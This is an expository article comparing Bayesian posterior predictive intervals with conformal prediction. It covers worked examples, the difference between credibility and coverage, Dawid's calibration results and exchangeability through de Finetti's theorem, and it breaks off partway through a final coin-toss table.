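# Bayesian predictive intervals and conformal prediction when the model is wrong

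## How the two kinds of prediction interval are built

A prediction interval is a range of values for an outcome not yet observed, together with a probability that the outcome will fall in that range. For example, a hospital that expects a patient to stay 5 days can plan its beds better if it also knows there is an 80 per cent probability that the stay will last between 3.2 and 6.8 days. When the outcome is a category, such as a diagnosis, the equivalent is a prediction set, which is a list of labels that should include the correct one.

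Bayesian statistics derives the interval from a probability model of how the data arise. Conformal prediction takes any prediction rule, ranks the sizes of its errors on cases with known outcomes, and makes the interval wide enough to cover most of those errors. The Bayesian approach goes back to the eighteenth century. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace the earliest forms of conformal prediction to papers that Gammerman, Vovk and colleagues published in 1998 and 1999.

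Both methods use n past cases, each with an input x (such as the patient's age and diagnosis) and an outcome y (such as the length of stay). A new case has a known input and an unknown outcome. The user chooses a tolerable error rate α, and 1 − α is the nominal level, or advertised probability. In the worked examples below, α is 0.2, so the nominal level is 80 per cent.

### The Bayesian construction

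A Bayesian analysis needs two ingredients. The likelihood is a formula f(y | x, θ) for the probability of each outcome y at input x, supposing that an unknown quantity θ, the parameter, has a particular value. (For outcomes on a continuous scale the formula gives a probability density, and areas under the curve are probabilities.) The prior π(θ) is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, which the analyst writes down before seeing the data. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior distribution, the distribution of θ given the observed data D:

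π(θ | D) ∝ π(θ) × f(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × f(yₙ | xₙ, θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and a final rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1. A value of θ gains more weight the more probable it makes the observed outcomes.

The posterior concerns θ, but the hospital wants to know about the next patient. The posterior predictive distribution supplies this. It is the probability distribution of a new outcome given the observed data, averaged over the parameter values that remain plausible. Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, write it as

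p(y | x, D) = ∫ f(y | x, θ) π(θ | D) dθ

where x is now the input of the new case. A simulation makes the integral concrete. Draw one value of θ from the posterior, then draw one outcome from the likelihood with θ set to that value, and repeat many thousands of times; the histogram of the outcomes approximates the posterior predictive distribution. For most models of any complexity no closed formula exists, and analysts do in fact compute it by random sampling of this sort.

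A credible predictive interval is a set of outcomes that holds a stated share, here 80 per cent, of the posterior predictive probability. Many sets qualify, so choosing one requires a rule. The highest-density interval contains every outcome whose density exceeds a cut-off, chosen so that the set holds exactly 80 per cent of the probability. No smaller set holds as much. If the distribution has two peaks, this interval may be two separate pieces. A common alternative is the equal-tailed interval, which leaves 10 per cent of the probability beyond each end. The two rules give the same interval for a symmetric distribution with a single peak.

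Suppose a laboratory measures an unknown quantity θ nine times with an instrument whose errors follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Before measuring, the analyst adopts the same distribution as the prior for θ. The nine readings average 2, and the analyst wants to predict the tenth.

The calculation is easiest in terms of precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The prior has a precision of 1 and each of the nine readings adds 1, so the posterior has a precision of 10 and a variance of 0.1. Its mean is the average of the prior mean and the mean of the readings, weighted by precision, which is (1 × 0 + 9 × 2) / 10 = 1.8. The tenth reading will be θ plus a new error. The remaining uncertainty about θ has variance 0.1 and the error has variance 1. The two are independent, so their variances add, and the posterior predictive distribution is N(1.8, 1.1).

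The predictive distribution has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of the square root of 1.1, about 1.049. A normal distribution holds 80 per cent of its probability within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean, so the 80 per cent credible predictive interval is 1.8 ± 1.34, or roughly 0.46 to 3.14.

Treating 1.8 as the exact value of θ and using the error variance alone gives 1.8 ± 1.28, which contains only about 78 per cent of the posterior predictive probability. The shortfall is small because nine readings already determine θ fairly precisely. After a single reading, the predictive variance would have been 1.5 and the half-width 1.57. As readings accumulate, the half-width shrinks towards 1.28 but not below it, because the instrument's error remains however well the laboratory knows θ.

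### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is the simplest conformal method and the one practitioners use most. It begins with a model that turns an input x into a prediction f̂(x). The model may be a linear regression, a neural network or a rule of thumb. The method also needs a nonconformity score, which rises as a case fits the model's predictions less well (a conformity score is higher for more typical cases). For numerical outcomes, the usual score is the absolute residual, |y − f̂(x)|, the distance between the outcome y and the prediction.

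The procedure has four steps.

1. Divide the labelled cases into two parts. Fit the model on one part only, and keep the other back as the calibration set.
2. Compute the score of every case in the calibration set.
3. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This is the threshold q̂.
4. For the new case, collect every outcome y whose score would be no greater than q̂. With absolute residuals this is the interval from f̂(x) − q̂ to f̂(x) + q̂.

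Suppose the hospital's calibration set consists of nine former patients, and the model's predictions of their stays were off by 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 3.0 days. With α = 0.2 the position is k = ⌈0.8 × 10⌉ = 8, and the eighth smallest residual is 1.8. If the model predicts a stay of 5.0 days for the new patient, the prediction set runs from 3.2 to 6.8 days.

Here n counts only the calibration cases, and the formula uses n + 1 because the new case is ranked too. The extra one matters most when there are few calibration cases. At α = 0.1 the hospital must use the ninth residual, 3.0, so a single large error widens the set to between 2.0 and 8.0 days. At α = 0.05 the formula gives a rank of ten, but there are only nine residuals, so by convention the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible outcome. A finite interval at the 95 per cent level requires at least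 19 calibration cases.

The same four steps work for categories. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) uses the example of an image classifier that estimates a probability for each possible label. The score is 1 minus the estimated probability of the true label, and the suggested calibration set is around 500 fresh images. If the threshold is 0.7, for example, the prediction set for a new image contains every label with an estimated probability of at least 0.3.

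The choice of score determines the shape and size of the prediction sets. Plain residuals give an interval of the same width for every patient, although some stays are much harder to predict than others. One remedy is to fit a second model σ̂(x) for the typical size of the error and divide each residual by it. The interval becomes f̂(x) ± q̂ σ̂(x), which is wider for cases that are harder to predict. Another remedy is conformalized quantile regression, which fits a lower and an upper limit directly, scores each calibration case by how far its outcome lies outside those limits (negative if it lies inside), and then moves both limits outwards by q̂, or inwards if q̂ is negative. A Bayesian posterior predictive density can also serve as a score.

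None of these choices affects the coverage guarantee, but a bad score produces useless sets. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case of a score that is random noise. The prediction set is then a random selection of labels, large enough to include the correct label as often as required.

### Full conformal prediction

Splitting leaves fewer cases for fitting the model and for setting the threshold, because each case is used for only one of these tasks. Fitting the model on all n cases and then taking the residuals of those same cases does not solve the problem. A model usually fits the data it has learned from better than it fits new data, so the residuals, and the threshold set from them, would be too small.

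Full conformal prediction avoids the problem by including the new case in the fit. The new case's outcome is unknown, so the method tries every candidate value. For each candidate y, it adds the new input with outcome y to the n past cases, refits the model on all n + 1, and computes the score of each case under the refitted model. It includes y in the prediction set if the new case's score is no greater than the kth smallest of the other n scores, with k as before.

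Consider an example with four past outcomes, 1, 2, 4 and 5, and no inputs, where the "model" is the plain average of the past outcomes and the candidate. With α = 0.2 the position is k = ⌈0.8 × 5⌉ = 4, so a candidate is included unless it lies further from the average than all four past outcomes do. For the candidate 5.5, the average is 3.5. The past outcomes lie 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5 away from it and the candidate lies 2.0 away, so the candidate is included. For the candidate 8, the average is 4, the past distances are 3, 2, 0 and 1, and the candidate's distance is 4, so it is excluded. Solving for the points where candidates change from included to excluded gives a prediction set from −0.33 to 6.33.

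The prediction set can equivalently be defined by hypothesis tests. A candidate's conformal p-value is the fraction of all n + 1 scores, its own included, that are at least as large as its own. A small p-value means that the completed case would look unusual among the others. The set contains every candidate whose p-value exceeds α. With α = 0.2, the candidate 5.5 is in the set because its p-value is 2/5, and the candidate 8 is not because its p-value is 1/5.

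On a continuous scale there are infinitely many candidates. In practice one tries a fine grid of values, although for some models, such as linear regression, algebra makes the grid unnecessary. Otherwise, refitting the model for each candidate takes a lot of computation and is impractical for a large neural network. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the score function does not depend on the n + 1 cases, because the model was fitted beforehand. No refitting is then needed, and the same threshold applies to every candidate.

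### Why conformal sets reach their nominal level

The conformal guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are names drawn from a hat without replacement, even though each draw affects the next.

Coverage is how often a method's prediction sets contain the true outcome over repeated data sets and new cases. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α.

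In full conformal prediction, whether the set covers the true outcome depends only on the fit in which the candidate equals that outcome. This fit uses n + 1 real cases, and the new one has no special role. Because the cases are exchangeable, their scores are too, provided that the fitting procedure ignores the order of the cases.

We rank the scores from 1 to n + 1, assuming for now that no two are equal. Exactly one case has rank 1, and by exchangeability every case is equally likely to be that one, so each has probability 1/(n + 1) of having rank 1. The same is true of every other rank, so the new case is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.

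The set contains the true outcome when the new score is no greater than the kth smallest of the other n scores. In that event at most k − 1 of the others lie below it, which is to say that its rank among all n + 1 is at most k. The probability of a rank of at most k is k/(n + 1), and so

coverage = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

In the hospital example this comes to 8/10, exactly 80 per cent. In general, rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, so the sets are not needlessly conservative. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the probability of a tie involving the new score limits the increase.

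The split method fits the model on the first part of the data, and the score is then a fixed function. Applying that function to exchangeable cases gives exchangeable scores.

The proof does not require a good model, a large sample or outcomes that follow a particular distribution. A poor model produces large residuals, which raise the threshold and widen the intervals. But the probability in the formula is an average over all data sets and all new cases, which statisticians call marginal coverage. This average can be high even if coverage is poor for some kinds of patient.

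### What it means for the model to be wrong

A model is misspecified when its likelihood or prior does not match how the data arise. The likelihood is misspecified when no value of θ reproduces the true distribution of the outcomes. Suppose the laboratory's instrument has an error variance of 4. The analyst's formula fixes the variance at 1 for every θ, so no estimate of θ can correct this. The calculation above used only the average of the nine readings, not their spread. Nine readings between 1.9 and 2.1 therefore give the same interval, 0.46 to 3.14, as nine readings between −8 and 12, as long as both sets average 2.

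The prior is wrong when it gives little or no probability to values of θ near the true one. If the true value is 10, it lies ten standard deviations from the centre of the prior N(0, 1). Nine readings that average 10 then give a posterior mean of 9 and an interval of 9 ± 1.34. This error shrinks with more data. After 99 readings with the same average, the posterior mean is 9.9. But more data cannot correct a prior that gives exactly zero probability to the true value and its surroundings, because Bayes' theorem multiplies by the prior, so the posterior probability there is also zero.

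*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) distinguishes three situations for an analyst with a list of candidate models, using definitions that go back to Bernardo and Smith in 1994. In the M-closed situation, the true model is on the list, although nobody knows which one it is. In the M-complete situation, a true model exists but is not on the list. In the M-open situation, the analyst knows that the true model is not on the list and cannot write it down, for lack of time, expertise or computing power.

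*Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) acknowledges some dispute over the boundary between M-complete and M-open, and counts a problem as M-open only if the analyst cannot even conceptualize the process behind the data. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) treats the labels as views that an analyst adopts, so an analyst who takes the M-closed view assumes that one of the candidates is true. This reading seems more useful for prediction intervals, since nobody can inspect the true model to check whether it is among the candidates. The laboratory's analyst in effect took the M-closed view, with the normal distributions of variance 1 as the candidates, and the figure of 80 per cent follows from that assumption and the prior.

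A conformal analyst may well use the same normal model, and it may be wrong in the same ways. The rank argument holds even if the model is wrong, but it requires the data to be exchangeable, and that assumption can fail too.

| Method | Assumes | Outputs | Promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible predictive interval | A correct likelihood and prior | A full probability distribution for the new outcome, and from it an interval | Probability 1 − α that the new outcome lies in the interval, given the data already seen |
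| Split conformal prediction | Exchangeable calibration and new cases; a model fitted on separate data | A set of outcomes, from a single fit | Marginal coverage of at least 1 − α, whatever the model |
| Full conformal prediction | Exchangeable past and new cases; a fitting procedure that ignores their order | A set of outcomes, from one refit per candidate | Marginal coverage of at least 1 − α, whatever the model |

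## Two meanings of "90 per cent": credibility and coverage

A figure of 90 per cent means different things for Bayesian and conformal intervals. In the Bayesian case it is a credibility, the probability that the interval contains the new outcome given the data already seen. Conformal prediction uses it for coverage, which is how often intervals built the same way would contain the new outcome over repeated data sets.

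In a credibility calculation, the data D and the endpoints of the interval are fixed, while the parameter θ and the new outcome are random. In a coverage calculation, the true distribution of the data is fixed but unknown, which amounts to fixing θ if the model is right. The data, the endpoints and the new outcome are all random. Fong and Holmes conclude in *Conformal Bayesian Computation* that credibility and coverage answer different questions, and that confusion begins when people treat them as answers to the same one.

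### How credibility and coverage are linked

Suppose that the prior and the likelihood are both right: nature draws θ from the prior π(θ), and then the data and the new outcome y from the likelihood. Let C(D) be the credible predictive interval computed from the data, and let c(θ) be its coverage when the parameter has the value θ. Then

∫ c(θ) π(θ) dθ = P(y ∈ C(D)) = ∫ P(y ∈ C(D) | D) m(D) dD = ∫ (1 − α) m(D) dD = 1 − α

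where m(D) is the probability density of the data set D, averaged over the prior. The two ends of the chain describe the same random draws, sorted in different ways. The left side sorts them by θ and the middle sorts them by data set. For every data set the interval holds 1 − α of the predictive probability by construction, so the overall average must be 1 − α as well. A credible predictive interval therefore has exactly its nominal coverage, averaged over the prior and the data.

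*Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* (Rubin, 2019) uses a simulation to show how frequentists and Bayesians use these draws. Each column of a large table represents one possible truth and contains many data sets generated under it. A frequentist, who judges a method by its performance over repeated data sets, computes the interval's success rate in each column and requires every column to reach the nominal level. A Bayesian gives each column a prior weight and looks only at the cells whose data match the observed data. The identity concerns the weighted average of the column rates, which can equal 90 per cent even when some columns fall far below it.

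A simple example has one observation y₁ from N(θ, 1) and the prior N(0, 1) on θ. The posterior predictive distribution for the next observation y₂ is N(y₁/2, 1.5), so the 90 per cent interval is y₁/2 ± 1.645 × √1.5, or y₁/2 ± 2.01. For a fixed θ, the difference y₂ − y₁/2 is normal with mean θ/2 and variance 1 + ¼ = 1.25. Coverage is the probability that this difference lies between −2.01 and 2.01.

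| True θ | Mean of y₂ − y₁/2 | Coverage of the 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 93 per cent |
| 1 | 0.5 | 90 per cent |
| 2 | 1 | 81 per cent |
| 3 | 1.5 | 68 per cent |
| 5 | 2.5 | 33 per cent |

The prior pulls the centre of the interval halfway towards zero, which raises coverage when θ is near zero and lowers it when θ is far away. Coverage averaged over the prior is still 90 per cent because the prior puts 68 per cent probability on values between −1 and 1, and only 0.3 per cent on values beyond ±3.

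A subjective Bayesian, for whom a probability expresses a person's degree of belief, has a good defence of the 68 per cent coverage at θ = 3. Anyone who holds this prior regards θ = 3 as nearly impossible, and accepts lower coverage there in return for shorter intervals where θ probably is. In this example, the interval y₁ ± 2.33 ignores the prior and has 90 per cent coverage at every θ, but the Bayesian interval is 13 per cent shorter. The frequentist objects that this trade-off is only as good as the weights the prior gives to different values of θ. A method with 90 per cent coverage at every θ needs no weights, and its coverage is still 90 per cent if θ happens to be 3.

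### Correct coverage that misleads once the data are in

Take two observations, each uniformly distributed between θ − ½ and θ + ½. Either one is equally likely to fall above or below θ, so half the time they fall on opposite sides of it. The interval between them is therefore a 50 per cent confidence interval for θ. (A confidence interval is the equivalent of a coverage guarantee for a parameter: an interval from a rule that captures θ with the stated probability, whatever the value of θ.)

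The Cambridge lecture notes *IB Statistics* give the example of two observations, 0.2 and 0.9. Every observation lies within ½ of θ, so two observations on the same side of θ are at most ½ apart. These are 0.7 apart, so θ must lie between them. The interval between the two observations contains θ in 50 per cent of repeated samples, but in this sample it is certain to contain θ.

How often the interval contains θ depends on the gap d between the observations. For a given gap, the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere within (1 − d)/2 of θ, and the interval contains θ when the midpoint is within d/2 of it. The coverage is therefore d/(1 − d) for gaps below ½ and 100 per cent for larger ones. Gaps above ½ occur a quarter of the time. The average coverage in the other three-quarters is one-third, so the overall coverage is exactly one-half.

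Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, retell this old example as a rescue at sea. Two bubbles rise from random points along a lost submersible 10 metres long, and the crew of the support vessel must find the hatch at its centre. If the bubbles are half a metre apart, the 50 per cent confidence interval between them contains the hatch only about 5 per cent of the time, and the interval is narrowest when the crew knows least about where the hatch is. A Bayesian who treats all positions as equally probable beforehand would take the middle half of the positions still possible. That interval has 50 per cent coverage whatever the gap between the bubbles and wherever the hatch is.

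Prediction sets behave in the same way. Full conformal prediction can use distance from the average as the score, with a deliberately low nominal level of one-third. Given two past observations, it then predicts the interval between them, because the middle one of three numbers is always the closest to their average. By the rank argument, this interval contains the third observation one-third of the time, averaged over data sets. But with uniform data, the probability that the third observation falls in a gap of length d is exactly d, so an analyst who knows that the data are uniform should expect success 90 per cent of the time after seeing a gap of 0.9, and only 5 per cent of the time after seeing a gap of 0.05.

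Morey and colleagues quote Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, as denying that the stated probability applies once the sample is drawn. In his theory, the user acts as if θ were in the interval, and the rule for computing intervals controls how often that action is wrong. Neyman (1977) recalls with amusement an exchange in which an authority on subjective statistics declared confidence intervals discredited, and a practising statistician replied that they met certain needs of applied work exactly.

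Almudevar (2026), in *Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem*, makes this defence precise by showing that one rule is best once the crew states what the interval is for. Suppose the crew will search the whole interval and wants the shortest average search that gives a 50 per cent chance of success. For a 10-metre craft, the best rule is to search every possible position if the bubbles are at least 2.9 metres apart, and otherwise not to search. Under this rule, the search covers 2.4 metres on average, compared with 3.3 for the Bayesian interval. If the length matters only when the search succeeds, a different rule is best.

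The frequentist's case is strongest for an organisation that runs many searches and is responsible for their overall results. It is little help to a crew that sees bubbles one metre apart, because the rule has no chance of success at that distance. That crew needs a probability that takes the gap into account. The uniform model gives one, but a conformal analyst who does not assume a model has no such formula.

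### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as forecast, so that, for example, it rains on 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Coherence means that a person's probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that no combination of bets at the corresponding odds guarantees a loss.

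In Dawid's setting, each day a forecaster who knows all past outcomes gives a probability for the next day's event. A checker selects days by any rule that does not depend on the selected day's outcome. The checker may take every day, only days with a forecast near 30 per cent, or only days after rain. By Dawid's theorem, as the number of selected days grows without limit, the difference between the proportion of those days on which the event occurs and their average forecast probability tends to zero. This happens with probability 1 under the forecaster's own distribution.

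In the proof, each day's error is 1 minus the forecast if the event occurs, and 0 minus the forecast if it does not. Given the past, the forecaster expects an error of zero, because the forecast is the conditional probability of the event. We divide the error on the first selected day by 1, on the second by 2, and so on, and keep a running total. This total is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. Its variance is at most ¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which stays below 0.42, and a martingale with bounded variance converges to a finite limit. A standard lemma about series then implies that the plain average of the errors tends to zero.

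A coherent forecaster who issues a 75 per cent credible predictive interval for the temperature in Denver every day is certain that, in the long run, 75 per cent of the intervals will contain the actual temperature. Coherence doesn't guarantee that this belief is true. But if the model includes the true distribution and the prior rules out none of the model's parameter values, then under mild conditions the forecasts do become calibrated.

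Dawid found this certainty disturbing. Suppose that over many years 80 per cent of the temperatures exceeded the forecaster's median. Each median already took the whole past record into account, so a coherent forecaster must still give probability ½ to the next temperature exceeding the next median. Correcting the forecasts because of the bad record would be incoherent. But no realistic forecaster thinks miscalibration is impossible, and Dawid wanted to keep Cromwell's rule, Dennis Lindley's name for the principle that no real possibility should have probability zero. He concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as users treat a computer system for medical diagnosis, trusting them while they work and revising them when they fail, even if doing so is incoherent.

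In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane defended the subjective position. Coherence requires only internal consistency, so a person who is certain of rain on every odd-numbered day and of no rain on every even-numbered day is coherent. A forecaster who has specified a full distribution has already stated how to respond to every possible record, and no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a claim about an infinite one. Kadane admitted that no one can specify such a distribution. *The calibration question* (1984) goes further and rejects limiting frequencies as irrelevant to evaluating any single probability. This position is consistent, but it gives a forecaster's employer no way to use results to tell whether the forecaster is good.

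Dawid had doubted whether any coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can. Any forecaster fails if it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below ½. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) strengthens the result by showing that the weather records on which a given forecaster is calibrated are topologically rare, although a Bayesian forecaster gives them probability 1. Belot imagines two players who build an infinite record by taking turns to add a finite block of days. A set of records is rare if the second player can always keep the record out of it. On each of her turns, she makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below ½, until the average error on either the high-forecast days or the low-forecast days is at least ¼ in size. The first player cannot stop this from recurring for ever, so the average errors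 never both settle at zero. Belot asks how rationality could require people to be certain of success at a task when they know that, among the possibilities, failure is typical.

Belot's objection depends on accepting this meaning of "typical", which involves no probabilities. The second player could also add ever longer runs of snowy days and then of snowless ones, so records in which the frequency of snow settles at any value are rare in this sense too. But an infinite exchangeable sequence has a stable frequency with probability 1, so a conformal analyst who assumes exchangeability sets aside the same troublesome records as the Bayesian does. The objection is strongest against the doctrine that rationality consists only of coherent belief. Belot sees no special problem for a pragmatic Bayesian statistician.

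### Cases of extreme disagreement

In the example with one observation, credibility and coverage differ greatly only when the prior is badly off. *Frasian Inference* (Wasserman, 2011) gives three harder examples, in which the unknown is an infinite list of numbers or a whole curve. All three concern estimation, not the prediction of a single outcome.

The first is to estimate an entire distribution function F, the curve that gives the probability of an outcome at or below each value. A frequentist band around the observed proportions, with half-width √(log(2/α)/(2n)), contains the whole curve with probability at least 1 − α for every F. With n = 100 observations and α = 0.1, the half-width is 0.12. The usual Bayesian method is a Dirichlet process, a prior over whole distributions that is centred on an initial guess. Its posterior centre is a weighted average of the guess and the observed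 proportions. Wasserman reports that the resulting 1 − α band in general has zero coverage at the least favourable F. Its coverage averaged over the prior is still 1 − α.

In the second problem, there are infinitely many unknown means, each measured once with noise. Wasserman knows of no prior whose 1 − α regions also have approximately 1 − α coverage, and he reads earlier results as suggesting that none exists, though he calls the question open. The third problem comes from James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov's work on missing data. In it, a frequentist interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but a Bayesian region with correct coverage can shrink no faster than at a logarithmic rate. If the sample grows from 100 to 10,000, the frequentist interval shrinks to a tenth of its length, while a region proportional to 1/log n would only halve.

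Wasserman's title honours the statistician Don Fraser, who held that users of Bayesian methods must study their coverage. "Frasian" methods combine Bayesian ingredients with a frequentist guarantee. For prediction, Wasserman proposes full conformal prediction with the posterior predictive density as the score, so that a bad prior makes the region longer without reducing its coverage. He illustrates this with two observations from N(5, 1), the prior N(0, 1) and a nominal level of 95 per cent. The ordinary Bayesian interval has a coverage of about 70 per cent, and the conformal region in his figure is longer. But a finite conformal region at the 95 per cent level needs at least 19 observations, so with only two the region must be the whole line, whatever the prior.

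### Calibrated Bayes

Many statisticians use both kinds of calculation, for different tasks. Little (2006), in *Calibrated Bayes*, argues that Bayesian methods are strong at drawing conclusions under an assumed model but weak at choosing or criticising one, and that the reverse is true of frequentist methods. As a compromise, he proposes drawing conclusions by Bayes' theorem, and choosing and testing the model by its performance over repeated data sets. He credits the idea to George Box and Donald Rubin, among others. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, argues that a Bayesian's tools should include frequency calculations. Little quotes Rubin's advice to be "Bayesian in principle and calibrated to the real world in practice".

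One of Little's examples shows why he wants the conclusions to be Bayesian. Seven normally distributed measurements have a mean of 1 and a sample standard deviation of 1. The standard 95 per cent interval for the true mean is 1 ± 0.92. If the true standard deviation is known to be 1.5, the interval becomes 1 ± 1.11. Suppose instead that the experimenter reports only that the true standard deviation is at least 1.5. Little knows of no interval that has exactly 95 per cent coverage and takes proper account of this information. The first interval still has exact coverage, but it does not use the report. It is narrower than the interval for a standard deviation of exactly 1.5, which makes no sense as a description of what the experimenter knows. The Bayesian interval, with a conventional prior cut off below 1.5, is 1 ± 1.45.

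The frequentist half of the compromise is then to test the model. A sample standard deviation of 1 is rather low if the true value is at least 1.5. Little simulates future data sets from the posterior predictive distribution and finds a sample variance as low as the observed one in about 6.5 per cent of them. He judges this low but not exceptional, and keeps the model. Such checks use the same data to fit and test the model, and critics have objected that the resulting probabilities are not properly calibrated.

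Gelman, in *Yes, checking calibration of probability forecasts is part of Bayesian statistics*, disputes that Bayesians borrow such checks from frequentists. Wasserman had called the election forecaster Nate Silver a frequentist because Silver tests whether events he gives a 40 per cent chance happen 40 per cent of the time. Gelman replies that this test groups cases by the forecast, which depends on the data, whereas frequentist coverage holds the unknown parameter fixed. Since nobody observes the parameter, almost any check against real outcomes has to group cases by the data instead. Wasserman answered in the comments that comparing a weather forecaster's numbers with the weather involves no parameter. Both agree that statisticians of either school should make the comparison, so the dispute is mostly about the label. Gelman's version is more demanding in one respect, because it requires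 a Bayesian's forecasts to be calibrated within any group of cases chosen without looking at the new outcomes, such as the southern states alone.

These tests need a record of many forecasts. For a single data set, Rubin suggests checking coverage only under the truths that could plausibly have produced it, which he calls conditional calibration. In the example with the prior N(0, 1), an observation of 3 makes values of θ near 3 plausible to anyone who does not trust the prior, and the interval's 68 per cent coverage there is a reason to doubt it. After an observation of 0, the same 68 per cent matters much less, because θ = 3 would require an error of three standard deviations.

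## Exchangeability as the common starting point

Conformal prediction requires exchangeable cases, and the usual Bayesian analysis assumes them too, though seldom by name. The Bayesian analysis multiplies the prior by one likelihood factor for each case, so the order of the cases doesn't affect the result. Both methods start from exchangeability but build on it differently.

### Exchangeable data need not be independent

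Statisticians often make the stronger assumption that cases are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that every case comes from the same distribution and seeing some cases does not change the probabilities for the others. Exchangeable cases need not be IID. For example, names drawn from a hat without replacement are exchangeable, but each draw changes the probabilities for the names that remain.

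Suppose an urn holds three white balls and two black ones, and someone draws three without putting any back. The probability of white, white, black is 3/5 × 2/4 × 2/3 = 1/5. The orders white, black, white and black, white, white also have probability 1/5. For any other mix of colours, the possible orders are again equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because drawing a white ball first lowers the probability that the second is white from 3/5 to 1/2.

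Tosses of a coin with unknown bias are dependent in the other direction. Let p be the coin's chance of landing heads, and suppose an observer considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally plausible. The observer's probability of heads is 1/2 for the first toss, and rises to 2/3 for the second if the first lands heads. The first toss has no physical effect on the second, but it carries information about p. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) explains that Bayesians do not treat such data as independent because independence would rule out learning about the next toss from the earlier ones.

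### De Finetti's theorem

Around 1930 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that, for infinite sequences, the coin of unknown bias is the general case. If an infinite sequence of zeros and ones is exchangeable, there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and every list of n results with k ones,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ μ(dp)

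The left side is the probability of that exact list. The term pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ on the right is the probability of getting the list from independent tosses of a coin with bias p, and the integral averages this probability over all biases, weighted by the distribution μ. The sequence therefore behaves as if someone had drawn a bias from μ and then tossed a coin with that bias for ever.

Fortini and Petrone explain that, under the theorem, the proportion of ones also converges to a limit with probability 1. That limit is p, the parameter in Bayesian terms, and its distribution before any data arrive is μ, the prior. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended the result in 1955 to nearly every kind of outcome that arises in practice. A distribution F then replaces p, and μ becomes a prior over distributions.

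Anyone who judges an infinite sequence exchangeable is thus committed to some prior, but the theorem does not determine which one or justify a parametric model. An analyst who assumes normal errors puts all of μ's weight on normal distributions, which is an assumption beyond exchangeability.

### What goes wrong with short sequences

The theorem fails for sequences that cannot be extended indefinitely while staying exchangeable. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) repeats a counterexample by Persi Diaconis that amounts to drawing both balls from an urn with one white ball and one black. The two possible orders each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. Two white balls are impossible, so the average of p² under μ must be zero, which requires μ to put all its weight on p = 0. Two black balls are also impossible, which requires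 μ to put all its weight on p = 1, and no μ can do both. Drawing a white ball from this urn makes a second white ball less likely, which cannot happen in a mixture of coins.

*Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) showed that the theorem is nearly true for the early part of a long exchangeable sequence. Given the values of n exchangeable cases but not their order, the first k are draws without replacement from an urn of balls labeled with those values. If we returned each ball after drawing it, the draws would be IID given the urn's contents, and the distribution of those contents would serve as μ. When k is small compared with n, returning the balls barely changes the joint distribution of the draws.

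The variation distance between the two distributions is twice the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. For outcomes with c possible values, this distance is at most 2ck/n. For ten binary results (k = 10) from a sequence that could run to a thousand (n = 1000), the bound is 0.04, so no probability is off by more than two percentage points. When the number of possible values is unlimited, the bound is k(k − 1)/n, which limits the error to 4.5 points with the same k and n. As n grows, both bounds shrink to zero, which gives de Finetti's theorem.

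For a fixed number of observations, an exchangeable distribution can give an event a much higher probability than any IID distribution can. Vovk (2025), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, considers N observations that turn out to be the numbers 1 to N in some order. Shuffled tickets numbered 1 to N are exchangeable and always give this result. Under any IID distribution its probability is at most N!/Nᴺ, which is 0.6 per cent for seven observations. The difference is smaller for binary data. Exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses has a probability of at most 2.52 per cent if the tosses are IID, but can be certain if they are only exchangeable.

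### One sequence of tosses, analysed both ways

Suppose nine tosses of a coin give eight heads and one tail, and α is 0.2. The Bayesian chooses a uniform prior μ, so the posterior density of p is 90p⁸(1 − p). Its mean, 9/11, is the probability that the tenth toss lands heads.

The conformal analyst needs no prior. The analyst can use the number of the ten tosses that had the other result as a toss's nonconformity score. If the tenth toss is a tail, the eight heads each score 2 and the two tails each score 8. Two of the ten scores are at least as large as the new one, so the p-value is 0.2. If the tenth toss is a head, it shares the lowest score with the other heads, so all ten scores are at least as large and the p-value is 1.

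| Tenth toss | Bayesian probability | Conformal p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 9/11, about 0.82 | 1 |
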